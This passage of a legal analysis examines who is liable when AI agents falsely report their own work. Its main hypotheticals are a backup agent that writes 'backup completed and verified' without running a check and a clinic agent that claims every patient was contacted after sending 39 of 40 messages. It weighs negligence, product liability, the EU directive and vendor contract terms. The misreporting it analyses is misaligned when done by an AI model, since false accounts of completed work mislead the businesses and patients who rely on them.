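A claimant can also be unable to meet the "but for" test when several companies contribute to one injury. Suppose the agents of a laboratory, a clinic and a hospital each wrongly report that they have passed on a patient's referral, and each mistake causes a three-week delay. After nine weeks, an infection has caused permanent damage. Doctors agree that all three delays made the infection worse, but they can't say that any one delay would have caused the damage alone or that avoiding one would have prevented it.

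English courts can deal with this through "material contribution". Mishcon de Reya explains that a claimant may succeed by showing that a defendant's breach of duty probably contributed materially to the harm, even if the breach was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. Courts already use this approach for industrial disease and medical negligence, and the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" against using it for AI. The patient would still have to prove that each company was careless.

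Increasing the risk of harm is different from contributing to the harm. The House of Lords accepted increased risk as sufficient in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where workers had breathed asbestos at several jobs and scientific evidence could not show which employer's fibres had caused their cancer. English courts have kept that exception narrow. A&O Shearman notes that they have not applied it outside personal injury, though the taskforce mentions arguments for doing so. For now, the wholesaler could not rely on it merely because an agent's reasoning was hard to reconstruct.

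Causation is harder to prove when two agents give the same false assurance. Suppose the backup agent and a separate monitoring agent both told the wholesaler that its data was safe, and it would have relied on either report alone. Each supplier could then argue that its own agent's report made no difference. American courts have long rejected this argument when two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, if either fire alone would have destroyed it. They hold both people liable because each fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss, and the same reasoning should apply to two false assurances.

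A company might also argue that its agent's unexpected behaviour broke the link between its own carelessness and the loss. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce thinks developers and deployers are generally not liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless it was obviously dangerous or they should have used their power to stop the misuse. The taskforce would excuse them for an AI's autonomous acts only if acts of that kind were unforeseeable, which the IT firm will struggle to show. But it accepts that courts may have to develop the law before they can hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems, including groups of agents that work together.

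### Losses the report was not meant to prevent

A false report can lead to losses that have little to do with its subject. In a well-known example from a 1996 House of Lords case, a mountaineer worries about his knee, and a doctor carelessly tells him that it is fine. He goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The bad advice caused the injury in the "but for" sense, but the doctor is not liable, because he was asked about the knee and not about the dangers of mountaineering.

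The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). The society, a small mutual lender, held long-term interest rate swaps to protect itself against changes in borrowing costs. From 2006, its auditors, Grant Thornton, carelessly advised that it could use "hedge accounting", which kept swings in the swaps' value out of its accounts. When Grant Thornton discovered the mistake in 2013, the society had to restate its accounts and no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator. It ended the swaps early, which cost it more than £32 million.

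Two lower courts held that this loss was outside the auditors' responsibility, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A court should identify the risk the advice was meant to guard against and then ask whether the loss came from that risk. The society had needed to know whether hedge accounting would let it carry out its plans within the capital rules, and the loss arose because it could not. The claimant has to prove that the loss falls within the scope of the auditors' responsibility. As a cross-check, a court can ask whether the loss would still have happened if the advice had been correct.

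The companion case, *Khan v Meadows*, was about a doctor's false assurance. DAC Beachcroft's *Khan v Meadows liability for unanticipated consequences of medical negligence* says that a woman asked her doctor whether she carried the haemophilia gene and came away believing that her children would not have the condition. Her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia, so the wrong advice was a "but for" cause of all the costs of raising him. But Outer Temple Chambers reports that the doctor had to pay only the costs associated with haemophilia, because the advice had not been about autism.

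The wholesaler's loss easily passes this test. The nightly message was meant to confirm that the wholesaler could recover its data, and if the message had been true, the wholesaler could have done so after the disk failed. The result would be different if the wholesaler's weekly routine had also included a virus scan, and thieves stole its customer list after it dropped the routine. The false message would be a cause of the theft, but a working backup would not have stopped the thieves. American courts reach similar results by limiting liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless.

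### Dividing the wholesaler's loss

The wholesaler lost $400,000. Suppose its weekly copy would have prevented 90% of that loss, and the rest came from records created after the last copy. Suppose also that a court reduces the damages by 25% because of the overlooked alert, and divides responsibility two to one between the IT firm and the developer.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss | | $400,000 |
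| Loss caused by the false report | 90% × $400,000 | $360,000 |
| Damages after the reduction for the alert | 75% × $360,000 | $270,000 |
| IT firm's share | 2/3 × $270,000 | $180,000 |
| Developer's share | 1/3 × $270,000 | $90,000 |

The wholesaler bears $130,000 of its own loss. Of this, $40,000 is for data that the weekly copy would not have saved, and the wholesaler might recover that sum through a separate claim that the firm did the backups badly. It bears the other $90,000 because it overlooked the alert.

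All the inputs are assumptions, including the 90%, the 25% and the two-to-one split. The calculation also assumes that reliance on the message was reasonable, that the wholesaler can prove it would have kept making the copy, and that both companies are liable to it. Strictly speaking, a court should deduct what the wholesaler saved by stopping the copy. Deducting one year's saving of $8,000 would reduce the $360,000 to $352,000 and the final award to $264,000.

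The 25% is the hardest figure to predict, because judges decide what is fair after comparing how blameworthy each side was and how much its conduct contributed to the loss. The taskforce's examples of careless claimants, quoted by Pinsent Masons, include someone "failing to intervene when errors first emerged", which fits the overlooked alert. Enyo Law adds that courts are less likely to blame a non-commercial user than a business. The reduction could be much larger. The UK Supreme Court halved Manchester Building Society's damages because the society had been overambitious in matching its swaps to its mortgages.

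In English law, as the taskforce notes, a claimant's carelessness can reduce damages for negligence but never eliminate them. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still generally bar a negligence claim if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss. Under that rule, the wholesaler would recover none of the $270,000 from either company because it overlooked the alert. Most other American states bar a claim only when the claimant's share of the fault is at least half, or more than half, depending on the state, so the wholesaler would still recover its $270,000. A claimant exactly half at fault, as the building society was, would recover half its loss in some of those states and nothing in others.

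If the wholesaler could prove deceit, English law would make no reduction for its carelessness, and the award would return to $360,000.

The split between the two companies depends on what each did wrong. The IT firm never tested a restore, and the developer built an agent that could write "verified" without running a check. Yao warns that proving AI failures are foreseeable in general does not settle how to divide the blame for a particular one. The log may be more useful. For example, if it showed that the IT firm had switched off a check that the developer had supplied, the firm's share should rise well above two thirds.

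In England, the wholesaler can collect the full $270,000 from the IT firm, which can then seek a $90,000 contribution from the developer, subject to any cap in their contract. If the developer was never liable to the wholesaler, which is quite likely for a purely financial loss, the firm would bear all $270,000 unless its contract with the developer gave it another claim. Many American states make each defendant pay only its own share. There, the wholesaler would lose the $90,000 if the developer were bankrupt.

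## Claiming that the false report was a product defect

To win a negligence claim, the clinic's patient has to show that people at a company were careless and that the company owed the patient a duty of care. Product liability requires neither, and the patient can use it against a developer they have never dealt with. But product law developed around objects that explode, collapse or poison people, and courts have mostly refused to apply it to false information. The developer will argue that the agent's report, "every patient contacted", is information, while the patient will argue that the software malfunctioned.

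### Mushroom guides and flight charts

American strict liability mostly derives from § 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It makes a business that sells a defective product liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took all possible care. The drafters did not define "product", but their examples, which include a car, a chair and an insecticide, are all objects.

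In 1988 two people ate wild mushrooms they thought were safe based on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book. Judge Joseph Sneed (1991), in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, rejected their claim for the Ninth Circuit. He distinguished the physical book from the ideas in it and held that only the physical book can be a product. He worried mainly that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful they had been. The mushroom hunters proposed limiting liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but he did not think a court could draw that line.

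Their better argument relied on a series of cases in which several courts had treated Jeppesen's charts for pilots as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The words and numbers on the chart were correct, but it showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly showed that an airport in West Virginia had a full instrument landing system. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was strictly liable even though it had accurately reproduced a faulty government landing procedure. A California court reached a similar result about a chart that left out the highest hill near a landing site.

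Sneed accepted these rulings but thought that a chart was a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use one. A compass maker can be liable if a faulty compass leads its owner over a cliff, even though the compass only gave a wrong reading. He suggested that software might belong in the same group if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". Although he did not need that remark to decide the case, and made it long before software could write its own reports, it is still among the most useful in American case law for the clinic's patient.

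A status report is more like a chart than a mushroom guide, because it concerns particular facts and people use it at a glance instead of checking for themselves. The case of the chart with the missing hill also suggests that a report could be defective because of what it omits. *Brocklesby* would help the patient if the backup agent had only passed on a false result from another company's program. The developer's best answer is that Jeppesen printed thousands of identical charts, whereas an agent writes each report afresh for one customer. The patient can reply that the product is the agent itself, which the developer does mass-produce.

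### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American ruling on chatbots as products is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and others after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to simulated characters on the company's app. Judge Anne Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the lawsuit at the outset, so she assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

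Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway began with the usual rule that ideas and words are not products, then looked at Garcia's allegations. Some concerned what the characters had said. Others concerned how the company had built the app, which did not confirm users' ages and gave users no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. The company had also given the characters human mannerisms, such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She drew on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app distracted the driver. The claimant in that case did not object to any idea the app conveyed.

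This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the alleged harm came through conversations. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But the same is true of almost anything a chatbot writes, since its developer could have designed it to write something else. If courts took the reasoning that far, almost nothing a chatbot writes would be protected expression. The clinic's patient does not need courts to go that far, because the complaint is that the developer built an agent that can report "every patient contacted" without comparing two lists. A judge can examine that design without evaluating any idea.

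Character Technologies also invoked the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company compared the output with video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, but did not explain how they were alike. Conway turned instead to a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI decide which posts are hateful and remove them. Conway thought the chatbot's output resembled that example, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at that stage.

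FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide. These objections are serious in a case about fictional characters, but they have much less force in a case about "backup completed and verified", which states a fact about one customer's data. American courts have long held businesses liable for careless factual statements to their customers, and Sneed pointed the mushroom hunters to the law of misrepresentation.

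The order also matters to companies that supply the underlying model. Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and provided computing services that the app could not have existed without. Conway found this sufficient at that stage, but said it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. By that reasoning, a company that only sells access to a general-purpose model has a reasonable defence, but the defence would be weaker if the company's engineers had helped the clinic's supplier design the agent's reports.

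The court refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review. The case settled in January 2026, along with others. In *The warning label*, scenarica notes that the settlements covered four states and came before any appeals court could review the ruling. Other judges may follow Conway's order, but they don't have to.

### The cases against OpenAI

According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), *Garcia* suggests that courts are extending to AI an approach they developed for social media, which focuses on how a platform functions rather than what its users post. The next big test will probably come in California, where a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the claimants say that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary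 customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). The families were still litigating these cases in November (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

Federal courts have not settled the matter either. OpenAI failed to get a lawsuit over a murder-suicide dismissed or paused, but the argument there was about a parallel lawsuit in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In September, OpenAI asked a Florida judge to dismiss a claim over a university shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product.

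Most of these lawsuits are about long conversations with people who were in distress or who later hurt others. *Winters v. OpenAI* is closer to the clinic case because it concerns reassurance that allegedly delayed treatment. None of the lawsuits is about an agent's account of its own work, so even a clear ruling for OpenAI might not settle whether a false status report can be a product defect.

### What makes a design defective

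If a court accepts that the agent is a product, the patient must still prove that it was defective. American courts distinguish a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from the intended design, from a design defect, which affects the whole product line. A court will probably treat the false report as a design defect, because every clinic runs the same software and the same model wrote both the true reports and the false one. The patient could argue for a manufacturing defect, where liability is strictest, on the ground that the developer meant the agent to count correctly and it failed once.

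Courts judge designs by two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. California allows claimants to use either. *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) involved a loader that injured its operator. The California Supreme Court held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

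The consumer-expectations test looks promising for the patient, because anyone can understand what "every patient contacted" means. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved the test for products that people can judge from everyday experience, and it doubted that jurors know how a car's parts should behave in every collision. A developer might argue that jurors don't know how a language model should behave either, but they don't need to know how a model works to see that 39 messages are too few for 40 patients. The greater danger to the patient's claim is that jurors will come to expect false reports, because an agent that exaggerated would then be as safe as people expected.

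The risk-utility test avoids that weakness. A design affects every customer, so the court should count costs and harms across all of them. Suppose 2,000 clinics use the agent, and each year one in a hundred has a missed patient whom nobody notices in time, at an average cost of $200,000. Automatically comparing the two lists would cost $300 per clinic and catch 90% of these errors.

- Expected harm without the comparison: 2,000 × 1% × $200,000 = $4,000,000 a year
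- Harm that the comparison would prevent: 90% × $4,000,000 = $3,600,000 a year
- Cost of the comparison: 2,000 × $300 = $600,000 a year

On these figures the design is defective. A court would do a very similar calculation in a negligence case, and critics of the test complain that it brings fault back into a supposedly strict form of liability. One practical difference is that the court judges the product, so the patient may not have to show what anyone at the developer knew. Another is that in California the developer would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

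An inadequate warning can also make a product defective, but that argument helps the patient less. As Conway noted in *Garcia*, a Florida claimant who did not read the existing warning usually cannot claim that its wording caused the injury. If nobody at the clinic opened the manual, a better warning in it would not have prevented the harm.

The patient might do better with the less-used § 402B of the Restatement. It makes a seller strictly liable for physical harm when the seller misrepresents a product's character or quality to the public and a consumer justifiably relies on the misrepresentation. A claim on the developer's website that the agent "confirms every contact" could qualify. The agent's own report would not, because it describes patients, not the software. The developer could also object that a patient is not a "consumer" of software that the clinic bought. In addition, Sneed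 refused to apply the section to the ideas in a book.

### The two cases in American courts

The patient would have to bring the product claim against the developer, because American courts generally treat clinics as providers of care and do not hold them strictly liable for the tools they use. The patient should be able to bring the claim without having used the agent. Florida's highest court, for example, extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976). But the patient must still prove that earlier treatment would have made a difference, and strict liability does not make that easier.

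Product liability offers the wholesaler very little because of the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on several oil tankers had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court, applying maritime law, held that the companies chartering the ships could not sue in tort for the repairs and lost income. A buyer can bargain for a warranty against such losses. Most states now have a similar rule, which would exclude a claim for the wholesaler's missed orders. The rule might not cover the cost of rebuilding the records if a court regarded the data as property separate from the agent.

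Even then, some states would limit the wholesaler to a contract claim. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), dairy farmers in Michigan alleged that a badly designed milking system had injured their cows. The cows were separate property, but the court applied the economic loss rule because commercial buyers could have foreseen this risk and bargained over it. Data loss is an even more obvious risk to anyone buying backups. The IT firm would also argue that it sold the wholesaler a service, not a product.

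The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would change much of this. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the wholesaler could try to recover its losses from the missed orders. A deployer such as the IT firm could be liable as a developer if it had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability and let states pass stronger laws. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

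### The new European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. As the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains, the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must change their own laws by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

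Agents already on sale stay under the old rules unless a later change amounts to a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no other threshold, the term means a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that alters or increases the danger. Replacing the model inside an agent could qualify, though a developer that had planned for such replacements in its risk assessment could argue otherwise.

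The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which can include the company that trained the underlying model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A free, open-source model supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial agent is responsible for its defects.

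A clinic that only uses the agent is not a manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue it under national law. The clinic becomes a manufacturer if it develops the agent for its own use, or if it presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the agent. A hospital that commissions an agent and puts its logo on it may therefore take on strict liability without intending to.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would protect the developer less here than in a misrepresentation case. According to the recitals (the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a directive), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour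 causes.

The wholesaler cannot claim under the directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes pure economic loss as an independent ground for liability, and the loss of data used for professional purposes. Those two exclusions would also defeat a claim by a sole trader who ran the same business. The rules are stricter for data than for objects. If a defective agent caused a fire that destroyed a laptop used for both work and family life, the owner could claim for the laptop but not for the files that served both purposes.

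A private individual is in a better position. Suppose an agent falsely tells a retired photographer that it has backed up 30 years of family pictures, and a disk then fails. The directive covers the destruction of private data, including the cost of restoring it. The European Parliament and Council note that losing data may cause no financial loss if the victim has a backup, but in this example the defect left the photographer without one.

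The patient can in principle recover damages for the injury, because the directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The remaining question is whether a false report can be a defect.

Before the directive passed, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Claimants did not have to be individuals or to have suffered physical harm, so the proposal might have helped a business like the wholesaler in countries whose law compensates for financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

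### Horseradish and smoke alarms

The strongest textual support for developers is Recital 13 of the new directive, which states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". Its examples are the content of media files and e-books, and the mere source code of software.

The sentence fits a ruling under the old directive, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) summarises. An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbalist's advice to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium. It reasoned that the advice was unrelated to the newspaper's presentation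 or use, and so was not one of the newspaper's own characteristics. The court added that the reader might still have a claim based on fault.

These texts give a developer a good argument. A false report, like other information, causes harm only when somebody believes it, whereas a faulty brake can cause harm whatever anyone believes. Courts have spent decades developing rules on duty and reasonable reliance that limit liability for false statements. A claimant could avoid all those rules by calling the statement a malfunction. The same argument would apply to a bad legal memo or a mistaken market summary, since software now writes both. Lawmakers knew that chatbots make mistakes when they adopted the exclusion of information in 2024, and it would mean very little if every false output were a software defect.

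The patient can answer that the lawmakers were thinking of content that exists before any software displays it, such as an e-book, which contains the same mistakes on every device. The agent's report did not exist until the agent ran, and recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". *Krone* is also easy to distinguish. *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered* reports that the court found the advice unrelated to the printed newspaper. The agent's report is about the agent's own work, and producing it is one of the agent's functions.

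The directive's treatment of safety devices is even more helpful. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A silent alarm misleads people by letting them believe there is no fire, yet the lawmakers regarded its failure as relevant to whether the product is defective. An agent that a clinic uses to make sure no patient misses an abnormal result has a similar purpose.

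The patient has the stronger argument, at least for reports that an agent makes about its own work. Such a report resembles the reading on a fuel gauge. The patient's complaint is that nothing connected the agent's report to the record of sent messages. A developer who objected that a gauge is physically connected to the tank, while a language model composes sentences, would be describing the defect that the patient alleges. This reasoning would not make every wrong answer a defect. A chatbot's opinion about someone's symptoms is much closer to the herbalist's column, although a claimant could still challenge the chatbot's design, as Garcia did.

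The patient could also try to avoid the argument by saying that the defect was the failure to send the message, which no one would call information. The developer would reply that every messaging system sometimes fails, and that the clinic's staff could have telephoned the patient if they had known. But the false report was the reason the staff did not know, so the patient should plead both failures together.

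Yao's way of sorting cases shows why the report is hard to classify. He looks to negligent misrepresentation when a person follows an AI's recommendations, and to strict product liability, among other rules, when an agent departs from its task without checking with the user. Both descriptions fit the clinic's case, because the agent left part of its task undone and the staff then relied on the agent's account of its work.

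### Proving the case in Europe

A patient rarely has access to an agent's logs or test results. Under the new directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. To show plausibility, the patient might present the abnormal result, proof that no message arrived, and the agent's report that everyone had received one. Any disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

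The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer does not disclose what the court ordered. It must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example by failing to keep logs that the law requires. The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

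Many cases may depend on whether a false report is an obvious malfunction. The patient could show the judge a laboratory list with 40 names, a log with 39 messages and the agent's report that it had messaged everyone on the list. No expert would need to explain what went wrong. The developer would argue that people expect occasional mistakes from AI but don't expect bottles to explode. That seems a weak answer when the agent got a simple count wrong, but it would be fair if the agent had misjudged an ambiguous scan.

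In complex cases, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure but shows that what they are trying to prove is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to rely on the presumption. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

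They may not help a patient whose chances were already poor. If "likely" means more likely than not, a patient with the same odds as Malcolm Gregg still could not show that the delay had caused the loss of ten-year survival. The directive does not define the word, so national courts may disagree until the Court of Justice interprets it. Those courts will also keep applying their own rules on how much compensation to award.

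The developer can try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence is very unlikely to work for an agent launched now, because research on agents' false reports has already been published. The developer also cannot usually escape liability by showing that the problem arose after launch, if it came from an update the developer controlled. Under the directive, the developer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the clinic for not checking, because the clinic is a third party. The patient's own carelessness can reduce it, for example if the patient ignored a letter from the clinic.

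Time limits could matter when a false report delays a diagnosis. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, but the limit rises to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Within those limits, the patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

### The gap in the United Kingdom

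In the United Kingdom, the same patient would probably have no product claim, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods", a term that probably excludes pure software. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats the Act as a limited exception to the general rule that liability for AI requires fault.

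The result can depend on how the software is supplied. A patient could claim that a bedside machine containing the clinic's agent was defective, but would have to prove negligence if the same program ran on a remote server. English judges struggled with a similar distinction when software came on disks, though it was easier to accept then. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), about faulty software that led a council to overestimate its population, one Court of Appeal judge said that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program itself is not.

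The Law Commission's review may lead Parliament to extend the Act to software, but the wholesaler would gain nothing unless Parliament also extended it to business losses. In the patient's case, the dispute would then be over how safe people are entitled to expect an imperfect agent to be. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could detect it. The judge held that the blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and had not accepted the risk.

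A developer that knows its agent sometimes reports unfinished work as complete would be in a similar position if patients did not know about this. Later English judges have been more willing to consider a product's benefits and whether the producer could have avoided the risk. That approach would favour a developer whose agent missed fewer patients than human staff do, but only if no simple check would have caught the ones it missed.

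## Checking what contracts and insurance change

The wholesaler's $270,000 award in the backup case depends on negligence, misrepresentation and its contract with the IT firm. Under the same contract, the wholesaler may lose most of that money. The IT firm's contract with the developer can also change who finally pays, even though the wholesaler has never seen it.

### How terms move the loss

A warranty is a promise about what a product or service will do, and a supplier that sells "as is" declines to give one. An exclusion clause often removes liability for lost profits or lost data, while a cap limits total liability to a fixed sum or to what the customer has recently paid. An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else owes to a third party. Suppliers also require customers to review output, which lets them blame the customer if nobody reviewed it.

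In the earlier calculation, the IT firm bore $180,000 of the award and the developer bore $90,000. If their contract caps the developer's liability at $50,000, then in England the wholesaler can still collect $270,000 from the IT firm, but the firm recovers only $50,000 from the developer and bears $220,000.

| Terms between the IT firm and the developer | IT firm bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
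| No cap | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| Cap of $50,000 | $220,000 | $50,000 |
| Cap of one year's fees, here $3,000 | $267,000 | $3,000 |
| IT firm indemnifies the developer | $270,000 | $0 |

The IT firm's contract with the wholesaler probably caps the firm's liability. If the cap is one year's fees, $24,000, the wholesaler loses $246,000 of its award unless the cap does not apply or the wholesaler can recover from the developer.

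### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, apply to businesses that build on its models. These businesses must decide whether a human should review outputs before they use or share them, and must warn their own users not to rely on "factual assertions" in outputs without independently checking them. "Backup completed and verified" is a factual assertion, so a company that built the backup agent on Anthropic's models would have to warn its users not to rely on that message without checking it.

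Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are accurate or complete. It limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. Most of the losses from a failed backup are of these kinds, so a customer might not recover even the capped sum. The limits apply to negligence and product liability, with no stated exception for gross negligence. Anthropic indemnifies customers without a cap, but only against intellectual property claims. It would defend a clinic's supplier if an output infringed a copyright, but not if an output falsely reported that a patient had received a message.

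OpenAI's May 2025 *Services Agreement* also makes the customer responsible for evaluating accuracy and caps liability at 12 months' fees. The January 2026 version kept that cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the contract. The 2025 version is more favourable to customers in two ways. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation. If the documentation said the agent runs a check before reporting that it has, a false "verified" might breach that warranty.

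But the customer must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the customer's applications, and the cap does not limit this indemnity. If the wholesaler sued OpenAI over the nightly message, the company that built the agent could have to pay both the damages and OpenAI's lawyers.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, deal with agents more directly. Under these terms, users are responsible for the actions agents take for them and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing the agents' communications. Customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify the information it provides. A clinic using that product would struggle to blame OpenAI for a false assurance of "every patient contacted" if its staff had never compared the two lists.

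Consumers can recover less money and get similar instructions. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), American users agree not to treat output as their only source of truth, and OpenAI's liability is capped at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also cover "Actions" the software takes for users, who should not rely on them without confirming their accuracy. Anthropic's cap is the greater of $100 or six months' fees, and users must indemnify the company against claims arising from their use. An American photographer who paid $20 a month for an agent that falsely reported backing up 30 years of pictures could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, if the caps held.

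In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises consumers reasonable skill and care, accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses and leaves their statutory rights intact. The liability cap of $100 or a year's fees applies only to business use. The product is much the same in Europe and the United States, so the difference in terms probably reflects European consumer law.

### When the terms fail

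Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude or limit liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can limit liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. The surveyor's disclaimer in *Smith v Eric S Bush* failed that test. The House of Lords considered that Mrs Smith had no power to negotiate, that a second survey would have strained her budget, and that surveyors could insure against such claims.

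Businesses can use the Act too. In *St Albans v ICL*, the faulty software cost the council about £1.3 million, and ICL relied on a clause capping its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance and could not justify the much lower cap. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price of a software system because two experienced businesses of similar strength had negotiated the contract. The wholesaler's prospects would depend on whether it had a real chance to negotiate and how much insurance the IT firm carried. A British customer of Anthropic cannot count on the Act, because Anthropic's business terms are governed by Irish law.

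Consumers have more protection because few of them study the terms they accept. Birhane (2026) analyzes the terms of six generative AI services and notes that such terms bind users who often do not understand them well. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes unfair terms unenforceable against consumers and stops a trader from excluding its duty to take reasonable care in providing a service. German courts strike out standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence or for carelessly injuring someone's health, and they apply similar limits to contracts between businesses.

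American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, with exceptions for the worst conduct. Under California's Civil Code, people cannot contract out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also invalidates clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. A wholesaler that proved deceit could therefore recover more than the cap. The same court held in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) that a hospital could not enforce a release it had required a patient to sign on admission, so the clinic could not protect itself by having patients sign a release at reception.

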